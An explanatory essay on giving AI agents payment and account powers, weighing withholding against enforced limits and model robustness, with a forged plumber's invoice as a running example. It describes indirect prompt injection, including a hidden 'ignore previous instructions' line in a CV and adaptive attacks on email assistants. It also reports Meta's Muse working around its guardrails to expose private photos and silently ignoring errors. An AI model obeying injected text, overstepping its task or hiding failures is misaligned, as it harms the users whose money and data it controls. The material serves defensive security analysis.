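# Should software let AI agents spend money and act on accounts? Security policy, bounded risk and the case for withholding

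## What changes when a language model can spend money or act on an account?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and chooses its own steps towards a task somebody has given it. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and a tool is a function the model can call to do something outside itself, such as send an email or make a payment. Most people first used language models as chatbots that answer questions, but software makers have been connecting agents to mailboxes, payment cards and bank accounts.

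AI companies at first limited what their agents could do with money. OpenAI's 2025 agent asked its user for permission before making a purchase, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP, the American association for older people. In May 2026 the company let some ChatGPT users link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions, but the connection was read-only, so ChatGPT could analyse balances but not move money (Quartz, 2026). By November ChatGPT had a Wallet feature that lets its agents buy things, which Bonk (2026) reported with evident misgivings in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*. Meta had already gone further in September with Muse, an agent that can use whichever email, calendar, payment, health and shopping apps a person chooses to connect, according to the Reuters report *Meta launches AI agent that can access other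 apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026). Companies can also buy agents that read invoices, match them against purchase orders and pay them, such as those described in July in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026).

All of these products except the read-only bank link let a model take consequential actions, meaning ones that move money, change an account, delete something or send information out. People disagree about whether software should allow this, and much of the disagreement depends on fairly simple facts about how an agent works.

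### How an agent acts

The model itself never touches a bank. Anthropic, in *How tool use works*, its guide for developers who build on the Claude models, describes a division of labour in which the model asks and ordinary code acts. For tools that run in the developer's own program, the cycle goes like this:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one accepts.
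2. The model replies with a structured request, which names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The program runs the tool and collects the result.
4. The program sends the model the original request again, with the model's own reply and the tool's result added.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool.

Money moves at step 3. The program holds the user's credentials (a password, a card number, or a bank-issued access token) and sends them with the payment. Unless the payment system marks agents' payments in some way, the bank has no reason to treat the payment as anything but a valid instruction from a customer.

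Ordinary code sits between the model's request and the payment, so a developer can add a check there that refuses the request whatever the model wrote. This external enforcement works best when the tool is narrow, such as a "pay" function that takes a payee and an amount, because the check then has specific values to inspect. Anthropic also publishes tools for controlling a desktop or a browser. With these, the request may only be a click at some point on the screen, and code cannot easily tell a click that makes a payment from one that turns a page. Anthropic runs some other tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and a developer who uses them normally receives the result after the tool has run.

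Step 4 matters just as much, because whatever a tool fetches goes into the same running text as the user's request. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes a whole session as one growing document to which the user, the model and each tool result add text. A plain chatbot's document contains mostly what its user typed, while an agent's fills up with emails and web pages. Much of that material is untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user could have created.

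### An agent that pays the household bills

Suppose a householder asks an agent to pay the household bills it finds in an inbox. The agent has one tool that searches and reads the inbox, and another that pays from a card account the householder opened for this purpose, with a limit of $200 a month. The account can pay a company by card or send money to any bank account whose details the agent supplies. Rent and electricity are paid by direct debit, so the agent handles only the phone, the water and any other bills that arrive.

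In March a plumber fixed a leaking valve and emailed an invoice for $90, which the agent paid. In June the plumber came back for a second job. An email now arrives with an invoice for $140. The invoice has the plumber's name at the top, a correct description of the work and, near the bottom, a notice that the business has changed banks, with new account details for this and future payments.

The line about the new account may be true, since small businesses do change banks and tell their customers by email. It may also be forged, since anyone who has broken into the plumber's mailbox can copy the real invoice and replace the account number. The wording could be identical in both cases, so reading it carefully will not show whether it is real. A cautious person would call the plumber on the number printed on the March invoice, but the agent has no telephone and was told to pay the bills.

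If a chatbot without tools is shown the same email and wrongly says the invoice looks all right, the householder has received bad advice but still has the $140. The householder must still open the bank's app, type in the new account number and confirm the payment, and may have second thoughts at any point. An agent that makes the same mistake sends the money before anyone has read anything. Recovering it then depends on the card issuer, the receiving bank and how soon somebody notices. People may not notice soon, because part of an agent's appeal is that it works unattended. Paul reported that each Muse agent, for instance, has its own virtual machine (a computer emulated in the cloud) and carries on with requests while its owner does something else.

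### Error, overreach and prompt injection

Bad payments have several causes, which need different remedies. One cause is simple error, with no attacker involved. In Paul's account of Meta's internal tests, an employee set Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. The bills agent could similarly pay the phone company twice or mistake a quotation for an invoice. In June, Fortune (2026) listed similar worries among banks and shops: a customer overspends, the agent buys the wrong item, or the customer later denies having authorised the purchase.

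An agent can also exceed its task. Another of Meta's testers asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent worked around its guardrails and exposed the tester's private iCloud photos. It used means that nobody had authorised, though nobody had attacked it and it had not misunderstood the request. A bill-paying agent would also overreach if it noticed that the boiler was due for a service, booked one and paid the plumber a deposit.

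Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted content changes what a language model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter uses a language model to score whether each CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated text it was supposed to judge as an instruction. The candidate didn't need access to the recruiter's system and only had to write something it would read. Security people call this indirect prompt injection. It is the kind that matters most for an agent with an inbox, because anyone who knows the address can write to it.

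The forged plumber's email described above contains no command to the model, though an attacker could add a hidden one telling the agent to send the whole month's $200 to the new account. The forgery is an ordinary lie of a kind that fools people in accounts departments, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find none. It still counts as prompt injection on the broad definition, since text from an attacker has changed where the model sends money. A model could therefore become very good at ignoring orders in emails and still pay the wrong person, because the email supplied a false fact and the task required the agent to use facts from emails.

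Attacks and errors can lose the same $140, but they differ in how they happen. Errors occur at some rate, which a developer can estimate by testing, while an attacker looks for a case the tests missed and then repeats it. Saltzer and Schroeder drew this distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper whose principles security courses still teach. They granted that safeguards against accident are often essential, but wrote that where people can deliberately bypass them, they "have little value in providing protection". An agent that pays the right plumber 999 times in 1,000 may be a good bookkeeper, but a developer can infer little from that rate about what happens when someone is trying to make it pay the wrong one.

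### The older principles

A security policy is a set of rules about who may do what to which resource, together with the means of enforcing them. Most of the ideas that security specialists apply to AI agents come from four texts written between 1972 and 1988.

The oldest is the reference monitor. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Physical security could not solve this, because the feared attacker was a malicious user with a legitimate account. The study proposed a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson judged GCOS III, an operating system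 of the day with between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too large to qualify.

In the household, the natural home for a reference monitor is the code that runs the payment tool. It could be short enough to test thoroughly. The language model would make a poor monitor on Anderson's terms, since its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights and nobody can test it exhaustively. Anderson suggested writing the permissions as a grid, with the parties down the side and the resources along the top. A cautious householder's grid might look like this:

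| | Inbox | Card account | List of approved payees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder | read, send, delete | pay, change the limit | add, change, remove |
| Bills agent | read | pay approved payees, up to $200 a month | read |
| Plumber | send a message to it | nothing | nothing |

This is stricter than the earlier arrangement, in which the agent could pay any account. The bottom row shows that the plumber, or someone posing as the plumber, has no rights over the card account. Yet in the earlier arrangement that person chooses the account number that the agent pays. Anderson's scheme assumes that the system has positively identified every user at all times, and the payment code does correctly identify the agent as the householder's. But the code cannot detect that the account number came from somebody else.

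Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation generalises Anderson's second requirement: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They drew two corollaries that apply to the plumber's email. The first is that designers should be sceptical of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. An approval that the householder gave in March for "the plumber" should not carry over in June to a new account number under the same name. The second is that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Here the householder asked for the payment but the email supplied the account number, so a check that attributes both to the householder is wrong about where the account number came from.

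Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege says that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The bills agent needs to read messages from perhaps five companies and pay them, but its inbox tool opens every message, including medical letters and password-reset emails, and its payment tool can pay anyone. Such excess is common because it is convenient. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the technology supplier SHI, told IT Brew for *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card could cause chaos* that people open up permissions to solve one problem and then forget to lock them down.

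Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings rather than laws. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designers should review it until they have accounted for the trouble or found it unimportant. This gives some support to both sides of the argument. A product that violates least privilege may still be fit to ship, but its maker should explain the violation.

Businesses care more about keeping their books right than about secrecy, which was the Air Force's main concern. David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) builds a theory on existing accounting practice. One half of the theory is the well-formed transaction, which means that staff may change the accounts only through procedures that keep them consistent. Double-entry bookkeeping does this by requiring every entry to have a matching one. A procedure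 that accepts data from outside must either convert it into something valid or reject it, whatever the data contains. The new account number in the plumber's email is data of this kind. If a household followed this rule, its payment tool would not accept the number until some procedure had confirmed it.

The other half is separation of duty, the principle that no single party can complete a sensitive transaction alone. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so a thief would need accomplices. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar idea, a lock that needs two keys, using the example of bank safe-deposit boxes. Households have never had much separation of duty, since one person usually hires the plumber, reads the invoice and pays. But that person remembers hiring the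 plumber, whereas an agent that reads and pays the invoice decides that the money is owed based on the email alone.

The question is more pressing for business agents. The suite that Bacudo described can both add new vendors and pay them, two jobs an accountant would normally keep separate. It divides its work among role-based agents and asks for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits, which may restore some of that separation. The degree of separation depends on whether the agents fail independently. Two copies of the same model reading the same forged invoice could easily make the same mistake, and the second would then approve whatever the first had approved.

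The last idea is the one specialists most often apply to agents. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a story, which Hardy called nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. The compiler had permission to write in the system directory where it kept its usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

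The trouble was that the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each and no way to indicate which authority it was using for which job. Hardy could find no faulty line of code. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The bills agent is in much the same position. The householder supplies the authority to pay, an email supplies the destination, and the payment tool receives the two as one request.

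Hardy's solution was the capability, a kind of token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no token for it to give the compiler. For the household, this would mean giving the agent a token for "the plumber's account, as confirmed in March" instead of a tool that accepts any account number. The forged email would then fail, because an attacker who supplies an account number still has no token for it. If the plumber really did change banks, the plumber would have to wait for the money until the householder issued a new token.

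Designers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C, writing for the NCSC, doubts that agents can be fixed as cleanly. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. A designer should therefore assume the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. With the bills agent as first described, the attacker could read the whole inbox and spend $200 a month.

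### Withhold, limit or trust the model

People who accept most of this still disagree about what software makers should do, and they fall roughly into three camps.

Some would withhold these abilities by leaving them out of the product. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes two people who doubt that agents can be made safe. The security writer Bruce Schneier says that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks", and the programmer Simon Willison strongly expects that nobody can safely build an agent into a browser extension. David C gives milder advice, that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. On this view, the bills agent should read the inbox, list what is due and leave the householder to pay. The case for withholding is strongest where the user cannot judge the risk and the attacker can try again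 every day with almost no effort. Withholding gives up most of the convenience, since someone who must check and pay every bill gains little more than a reminder.

Others would release these abilities within enforced limits. They can accept everything Schneier says about the model, because their safeguards do not depend on the model. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced a plan to work together on agents' payments, in which users could set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals, while Visa handled fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. The plan follows the card industry's reasoning that fraud will happen, so companies should keep each loss small and decide in advance who bears it. The household then risks at most $200 a month, which some people would gladly accept in return for no longer having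 to think about the water bill. This argument holds only if the limits cover the harm that matters, and a spending cap limits financial losses but does not protect the contents of the inbox.

A third camp would release agents once the model itself is resistant enough to manipulation. OpenAI relied partly on the model when it trained its 2025 agent to refuse bank transfers, a safeguard that would fail if someone manipulated the model into making one. Few companies argue that the model's resistance is enough on its own, but Meta comes fairly close. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had delayed Muse in April to make it more secure, and released it once further work let it "cross the threshold" on safety, security, privacy and model performance. Shah also said that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake, and he credited the whole architecture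 as well as the model, so Meta was not relying on resistance alone.

Relying on a model's resistance to deception is more defensible than critics usually allow. Employers trust bookkeepers even though a good forgery can fool them. Fixed rules cannot tell a plumber who has changed banks from a thief posing as one. They can only block both or let both through, so someone or something has to judge which is genuine. If a model became better than the householder at spotting forged invoices, refusing to let it pay would leave the householder less protected. It is hard to know when a model has reached that point, because it must withstand attackers who can study it and keep changing their approach until something works.

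## Does an agent break security policy in principle?

Good test results would not satisfy some critics. They argue that an agent which reads strangers' messages while holding its user's authority breaks security policy by design. Assembled from several authors, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A security policy has to hold against people who are trying to get round it.
2. A useful agent reads untrusted content, and what it reads affects what it does next.
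3. A language model cannot reliably separate its user's instructions from everything else it reads.
4. Someone who can write to the agent can therefore sometimes choose its actions, and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.
5. The agent acts with its user's authority, which the attacker lacks.
6. So an agent that can take consequential actions lets outsiders use authority that the policy denies them.

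Saltzer and Schroeder's distinction between accident and attack supports premise 1. Premise 2 is plainly true of an agent that pays bills from an inbox, and Hardy's compiler illustrates premise 5. Most of the dispute is about premises 3 and 4, and about whether the conclusion follows even if all five are true.

### Instructions and data

The NCSC's case for premise 3 rests on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Attackers have copied and altered entire databases this way. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains. According to David C, these attacks peaked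 around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to the better habits that have made them rare.

Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. A model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can label an email as data, train the model to prioritise its user's instructions, or screen incoming text for signs of an attack. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a boundary on a technology that has none. They make an attack less likely to work, whereas a parameterised query rules it out. Raghavan and Schneier (2025) similarly argue in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* that no mechanism exists to mark some tokens as more privileged than others, and that attackers can imitate any label a developer writes in ordinary text.

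This is good evidence about today's models, but not a proof about all possible ones. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls the problem unsolvable, but concedes in the next paragraph that nobody knows how much of it is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them.

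David C also relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the household's grid of permissions, the plumber had no rights over the card account, so the bills agent would lose the ability to pay as soon as it opened the plumber's bill. The rule is sound security practice, but it is clearly incompatible with the agent's task.

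Raghavan and Schneier see a more general trade-off, which they sum up as "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." The bills agent as first described is fast and smart because it can handle any invoice on the day it arrives, but it verifies nothing. Having somebody call the plumber first would be smart and secure but slow, and Raghavan and Schneier hold that AI cannot take over this checking. A simple program that pays a short list of known accounts would be fast and secure, but it couldn't pay a new one.

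They offer no proof of this trilemma, and it is less restrictive than it seems because a household can choose differently for each payment. The phone bill can be paid to a known account within seconds, while a payment to the plumber's new account waits for a phone call. Small businesses rarely change banks, so payments would seldom have to wait.

### An attacker who keeps trying

Premise 4 comes mainly from Willison. An article in the *Economist* had suggested that AI developers should learn from Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they could not trust their iron. Willison replied in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”* that this approach does not suit security, where "99% is a failing grade" because an attacker will find any attack that has a 1% chance of getting through.

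If every forged email had an independent 1% chance of success, a thief who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one payment, and a thief who sent 300 would have a 95% chance. Sending 300 emails costs almost nothing. Willison concludes that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the abilities an attack needs, and that the easiest to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out. This is difficult for an agent that pays bills, because its job is to send payments.

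But the failure rate may be far below 1%. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of even 0.05% would very probably have produced at least one leak. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, still thinks it is impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but grants that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks.

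However, Irarrázaval's agent had an easier job than the bills agent. Its instructions told it never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email, and no legitimate email would have required it to. A bills agent cannot follow a similar rule against making payments, because bills arrive by email.

Two mathematical results suggest that a filter in front of the model could not completely close whatever gap remains. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Suppose the wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and treats nearly identical prompts in nearly identical ways. If a prompt is changed gradually from safe to unsafe, the wrapper leaves every safe version unchanged, so it must also leave unchanged the version exactly on the boundary, where the model's output is no longer strictly safe. Under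 stronger assumptions, some clearly unsafe prompts get through as well.

The proof assumes that prompts vary continuously, but real text changes one character at a time, so the proof applies only loosely to actual filters. It also does not rule out a defense that uses better training, a different kind of model, or a filter that rejects some legitimate messages. A household might gladly accept such a filter if the alternative was losing $140.

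Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that a system's judgement has to be part of its intelligence rather than a separate filter. This weakens the case for guarding a large model with a small one. It does not particularly favour withholding, though, since it is equally a reason to improve the model's own judgement.

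### Deception without a command

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not catch the forged plumber's email, because it contains no instruction to the model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, build a broader argument on cases like this. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The right action depends on whether the head really approved it, and an agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones.

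They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. According to this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. A patient's diagnosis can properly go to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from disclosures to actions in general. For the plumber's email they might look like this:

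| Parameter | What the agent has to work out | In the plumber's email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is really asking? | The plumber, or a thief using the plumber's mailbox |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever holds the new account |
| Subject | Whose interests are at stake? | The householder's and the plumber's |
| Information type | What is the action? | A payment of $140 to an unfamiliar account |
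| Transmission principle | On what authority? | The householder's request to pay bills, which did not mention changes of bank |

On this account, prompt injection supplies a false value for one of the parameters, one that would make the action appropriate if it were true. A hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions is a crude false claim to authority. The forged invoice is a much more convincing false claim about the sender. An attacker can also try to sway the agent's judgement of what is fair without falsifying these facts. An attacker's email might say that the plumber cannot pay an apprentice until the householder settles the bill, and the agent cannot check whether this is true.

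Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian infer that no fixed rule can stop every such deception and still permit every legitimate request. The plumber's notice about the new account is an example.

### Two situations that look the same

They support this with a short proof that divides the information the agent has when it decides into verified evidence and unverified claims, then compares two states of the world.

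The agent should pay in the first state, where the plumber has changed banks, but not in the second, where a thief has broken into the plumber's email account. The agent has the same information in both states. It is verified that the email came from the plumber's usual address and that the plumber was due to visit in June, but the claim that the new account belongs to the plumber is unverified.

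Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays when it has this information. However cautious or trusting the agent is, *p* must be the same in both states because the agent has the same information in both. The agent therefore pays the thief with probability *p* and turns away the honest plumber with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or higher. An agent that always responds to the same information in the same way will get one of the two cases wrong every time.

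The proof is correct, and training can't get round it because training can only change *p*. But the proof concerns a matched pair of cases and does not give the agent's overall error rate, which also depends on how common each case is. Suppose that paying a thief costs the household $140, and that wrongly holding up an honest plumber costs $10 in apologies and delay. Always paying is then the cheaper rule as long as fewer than one in 15 such notices is forged. But that proportion isn't fixed, because thieves will send more forgeries once they learn that a popular agent always pays.

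### What happened in the email tests

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested these ideas on email assistants. They generated 4,200 pairs of work emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in a single clause. In one, the sender claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. In the other, the sender only mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. They then tested whether two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the two apart.

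The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. These detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test's design made poor results likely, because the emails contained none of the telltale phrases that such detectors look for, and a program that reads only the email has no information about what the user has authorised. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors catch cruder attacks, but they confirm that a filter cannot recognise a false claim of permission from its wording.

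The same emails then went to two assistants whose users had asked only for a summary. The one running on Llama 3.3, an older open model, still replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false claim and 49.8% of those that didn't. The other ran on SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against prompt injection, and did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claims made little difference to either assistant, so most of these mistakes were overreach rather than the result of deception.

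Attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker could adapt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model and revised them after each failure, with three separate runs of up to 15 emails in each of 150 scenarios. The assistant sent an unauthorised email within those attempts in 96.7% of scenarios. The fixed emails from the first test had succeeded in only 0.67% of scenarios, so a company that tested with those alone would have thought the assistant nearly immune.

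Persistence explains only part of the difference, since the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The attacker also had the assistant's instructions, which a thief writing to a stranger's agent might not have. Those instructions told the assistant to send an email whenever it judged this appropriate, without checking with the user. The test therefore measured how often an assistant misjudges when it has to decide alone, not how often it would be fooled if it could ask the user or if the action were a payment.

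Other tests in the paper had no attacker and gave more encouraging results. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's message combined a task the assistant was allowed to do with a forbidden request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of them. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the figure fell to zero, although the older GPT-5.2 still made the mistake in 12%. A householder can similarly prevent much overreach by telling the agent plainly what it may not do. Such instructions help less against a forgery, because it can make a payment to a thief appear to follow them.

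### Would a human clerk do any better?

The proof doesn't depend on the agent being a language model. Every step would also hold for a bookkeeper with the same email and no telephone, yet nobody concludes that employing bookkeepers is incompatible with security policy. The two main arguments for incompatibility should therefore be treated separately, because David C's concerns a defect of language models, which may follow instructions in text they should only read, while Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's concerns a shortage of information that a person couldn't overcome either.

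OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) bases its defence on a comparison between an agent and a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to the worker, and some of the lies will succeed, so the employer's computer system limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent as on a person in the same job. It also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. OpenAI sells agents and so has an interest in this view, but the argument does not depend on that prediction, because the refund limit works however gullible the worker is.

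The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. It argues that people can learn to recognise scams, whereas prompt injection is a technical flaw for OpenAI to fix. The objection is right about hidden commands. No competent recruiter would interview a candidate because a line in the CV ordered it, and customers should not have to accept software that does. The objection is less convincing about the forged invoice, because no fix to the model would reveal who owns a bank account.

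Schneier on Security gives a different reason to trust people more than language models. A drive-through worker who hears a strange request can stop and ask the manager, whereas a language model tends to decide without asking. Schneier on Security notes, however, that people are fooled all the time, citing a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their staff. It also attributes the models' failure to stop to engineering, which suggests that engineers could fix it. For example, a developer can write code that holds any payment to a new account and sends the householder a question about it.

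Critics also point to speed. Raghavan and Schneier warn that a faster loop leaves less time for verification, and an agent can pay a forged invoice before its owner has time to check it. But a developer can add a delay, and if payments to unfamiliar accounts waited for a day, the household would lose very little of the convenience.

The objection about scale is harder to answer. A thief who fools one bookkeeper learns only a little about how to fool the next, but agents that run on the same model are much more alike, so an email that deceives one will probably deceive many others. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that this can extend to different models. They reused the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, on other companies' models, and the emails succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. A thief who emptied a $200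 allowance in each of 10,000 households would collect $2 million, though no household would have lost more than it had agreed to risk.

Scale is the best reason to hold an agent to a stricter standard than a clerk, although uniformity also helps defenders. A developer who discovers an attack can protect every copy of the agent at once. David C advises logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works and may reveal themselves in the process. But developers can't respond until somebody notices the attack, and a household may take weeks to learn that its plumber never received the money.

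### What a phone call changes

The proof depends on the two situations looking identical, and a phone call to the number on the March invoice would distinguish them. The plumber will confirm the new account if the request is real and won't recognise it if someone is impersonating him. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in their appendix that their theorem is conditional, that it does not show that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment, and that additional verification can remove them. The "always" in their title also depends on the claim that ambiguous cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision, which they argue for but do not prove.

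Their reason is that attackers can invent endless situations, while each kind of check covers only some of them. A digital signature on the email may prove that it came from the plumber's mailbox but not who sent it. A thief who cannot change the account number might break into the systems of a company on the approved list, or a dishonest tradesman might bill for work that nobody did.

This worry is more serious for a general assistant than for one that pays bills. An email can do harm in many ways, but a payment has only a few parts, so code outside the model can check the account against a confirmed list and the amount against a limit. The code can't check whether the plumber replaced the valve, which only someone who was at home can confirm.

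### Which policy does the agent break?

Whether an attacker who fools the model has broken the policy depends on what the policy requires. The incompatibility argument assumes that the attacker always has. If the policy requires the agent to pay only what the household truly owes, neither an agent nor a human clerk can guarantee compliance. But if it requires that money go only to accounts the householder has confirmed, up to $200 a month, and ordinary code enforces this, even a completely deceived agent cannot break it.

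Security engineers have begun to design agents on the assumption that an attacker may control the model. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing rules on agents' tool calls, assumes in its security analysis that an attacker can make the agent propose any call. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that fixed rules outside the model limit the harm even when the attacker controls the model, and that adding filters to those rules does not improve the worst case. An attacker can still cause harm through actions that the rules permit.

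That remainder matters a great deal for an agent that pays bills. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares designs that isolate untrusted content from the model's decisions, and finds that four independent systems all have trouble with the same few cases. One is a payment whose details come from a document that the user told the agent to follow. The plumber's invoice is such a document. Isolation can stop an email from starting an unrequested payment, but here the householder requested one, and the email supplies only the account number. A confirmed list of payees would still stop the forgery.

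Government agencies have taken a position between the two sides. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, which suggests that the two are compatible. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments with the agent's excessive privileges. Its remedies include narrower permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. Yet it also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and warns that controls made for people do not always work for agents. A $200 allowance for confirmed payees might count as low-risk, but an inbox full of medical letters and password resets is sensitive.

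The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, goes further. It advises against any agent that takes in untrusted data and can reach security-critical systems, including remote services. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the bills agent, even with its confirmed list and monthly cap. The institute accepts that organisations can reduce the danger by restricting what an agent may do, but doubts that they can fully overcome a weakness in the model's design. That doubt may be reason enough to keep an agent out of a system that defends a power station, but the size of the remaining risk matters more than its existence to a household that has capped its losses at $200.

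## How often can attackers still take over an agent?

The remaining risk depends partly on how often attacks succeed. Companies that make language models usually report this as the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the attacker gets the action they wanted. They publish it in system cards, the documents of test results released with each new model. Rates published in 2026 for leading models range from zero to above 90%, and Claude Opus 5 alone has had results at both ends of that range, so the rates mean little without details of the tests.

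### How an attack test works

Somebody could test the bills agent by filling a mock inbox with ordinary mail, adding one email with a hidden instruction to send $200 to a stranger's account, and asking the agent to pay the bills. A short program then checks whether the agent sent the stranger the money. This is one scenario, and the tests that Anthropic reports each have between 14 and 129 scenarios.

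A test can use a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, which takes little effort to run. It can also use a person or a program that watches how the agent responds and revises each attack. An attacker with 200 tries will break more scenarios than an attacker with one, so some tables give the share of all attempts that succeeded, and others give the share of scenarios in which at least one did. If exactly one attempt in 200 works in every scenario, the first figure is 0.5% and the second is 100%.

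Testers can leave a product's safeguards on or switch them off. Anthropic has two safeguards against prompt injection. Its probes inspect what each tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A separate classifier blocks tool calls that seem dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode.

Even a minor setting can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Many models can write out their reasoning before they act, which Anthropic calls thinking. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that when Opus 5 was operating a computer screen, attacks on it succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking on and 3.57% with it off. The figures published in July had shown almost no difference. Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the tests, had since discovered that a default setting left thinking on during the runs labelled "without thinking".

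### Late 2025 and early 2026

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues gave evidence that fixed lists of attacks are a poor test of a defence. They attacked 12 recent defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, with methods tuned to each one, including automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and human guidance. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Anthropic cites the paper in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, where it warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

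The models of that period were also fairly easy to attack. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in a Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had higher rates, up to 92%.

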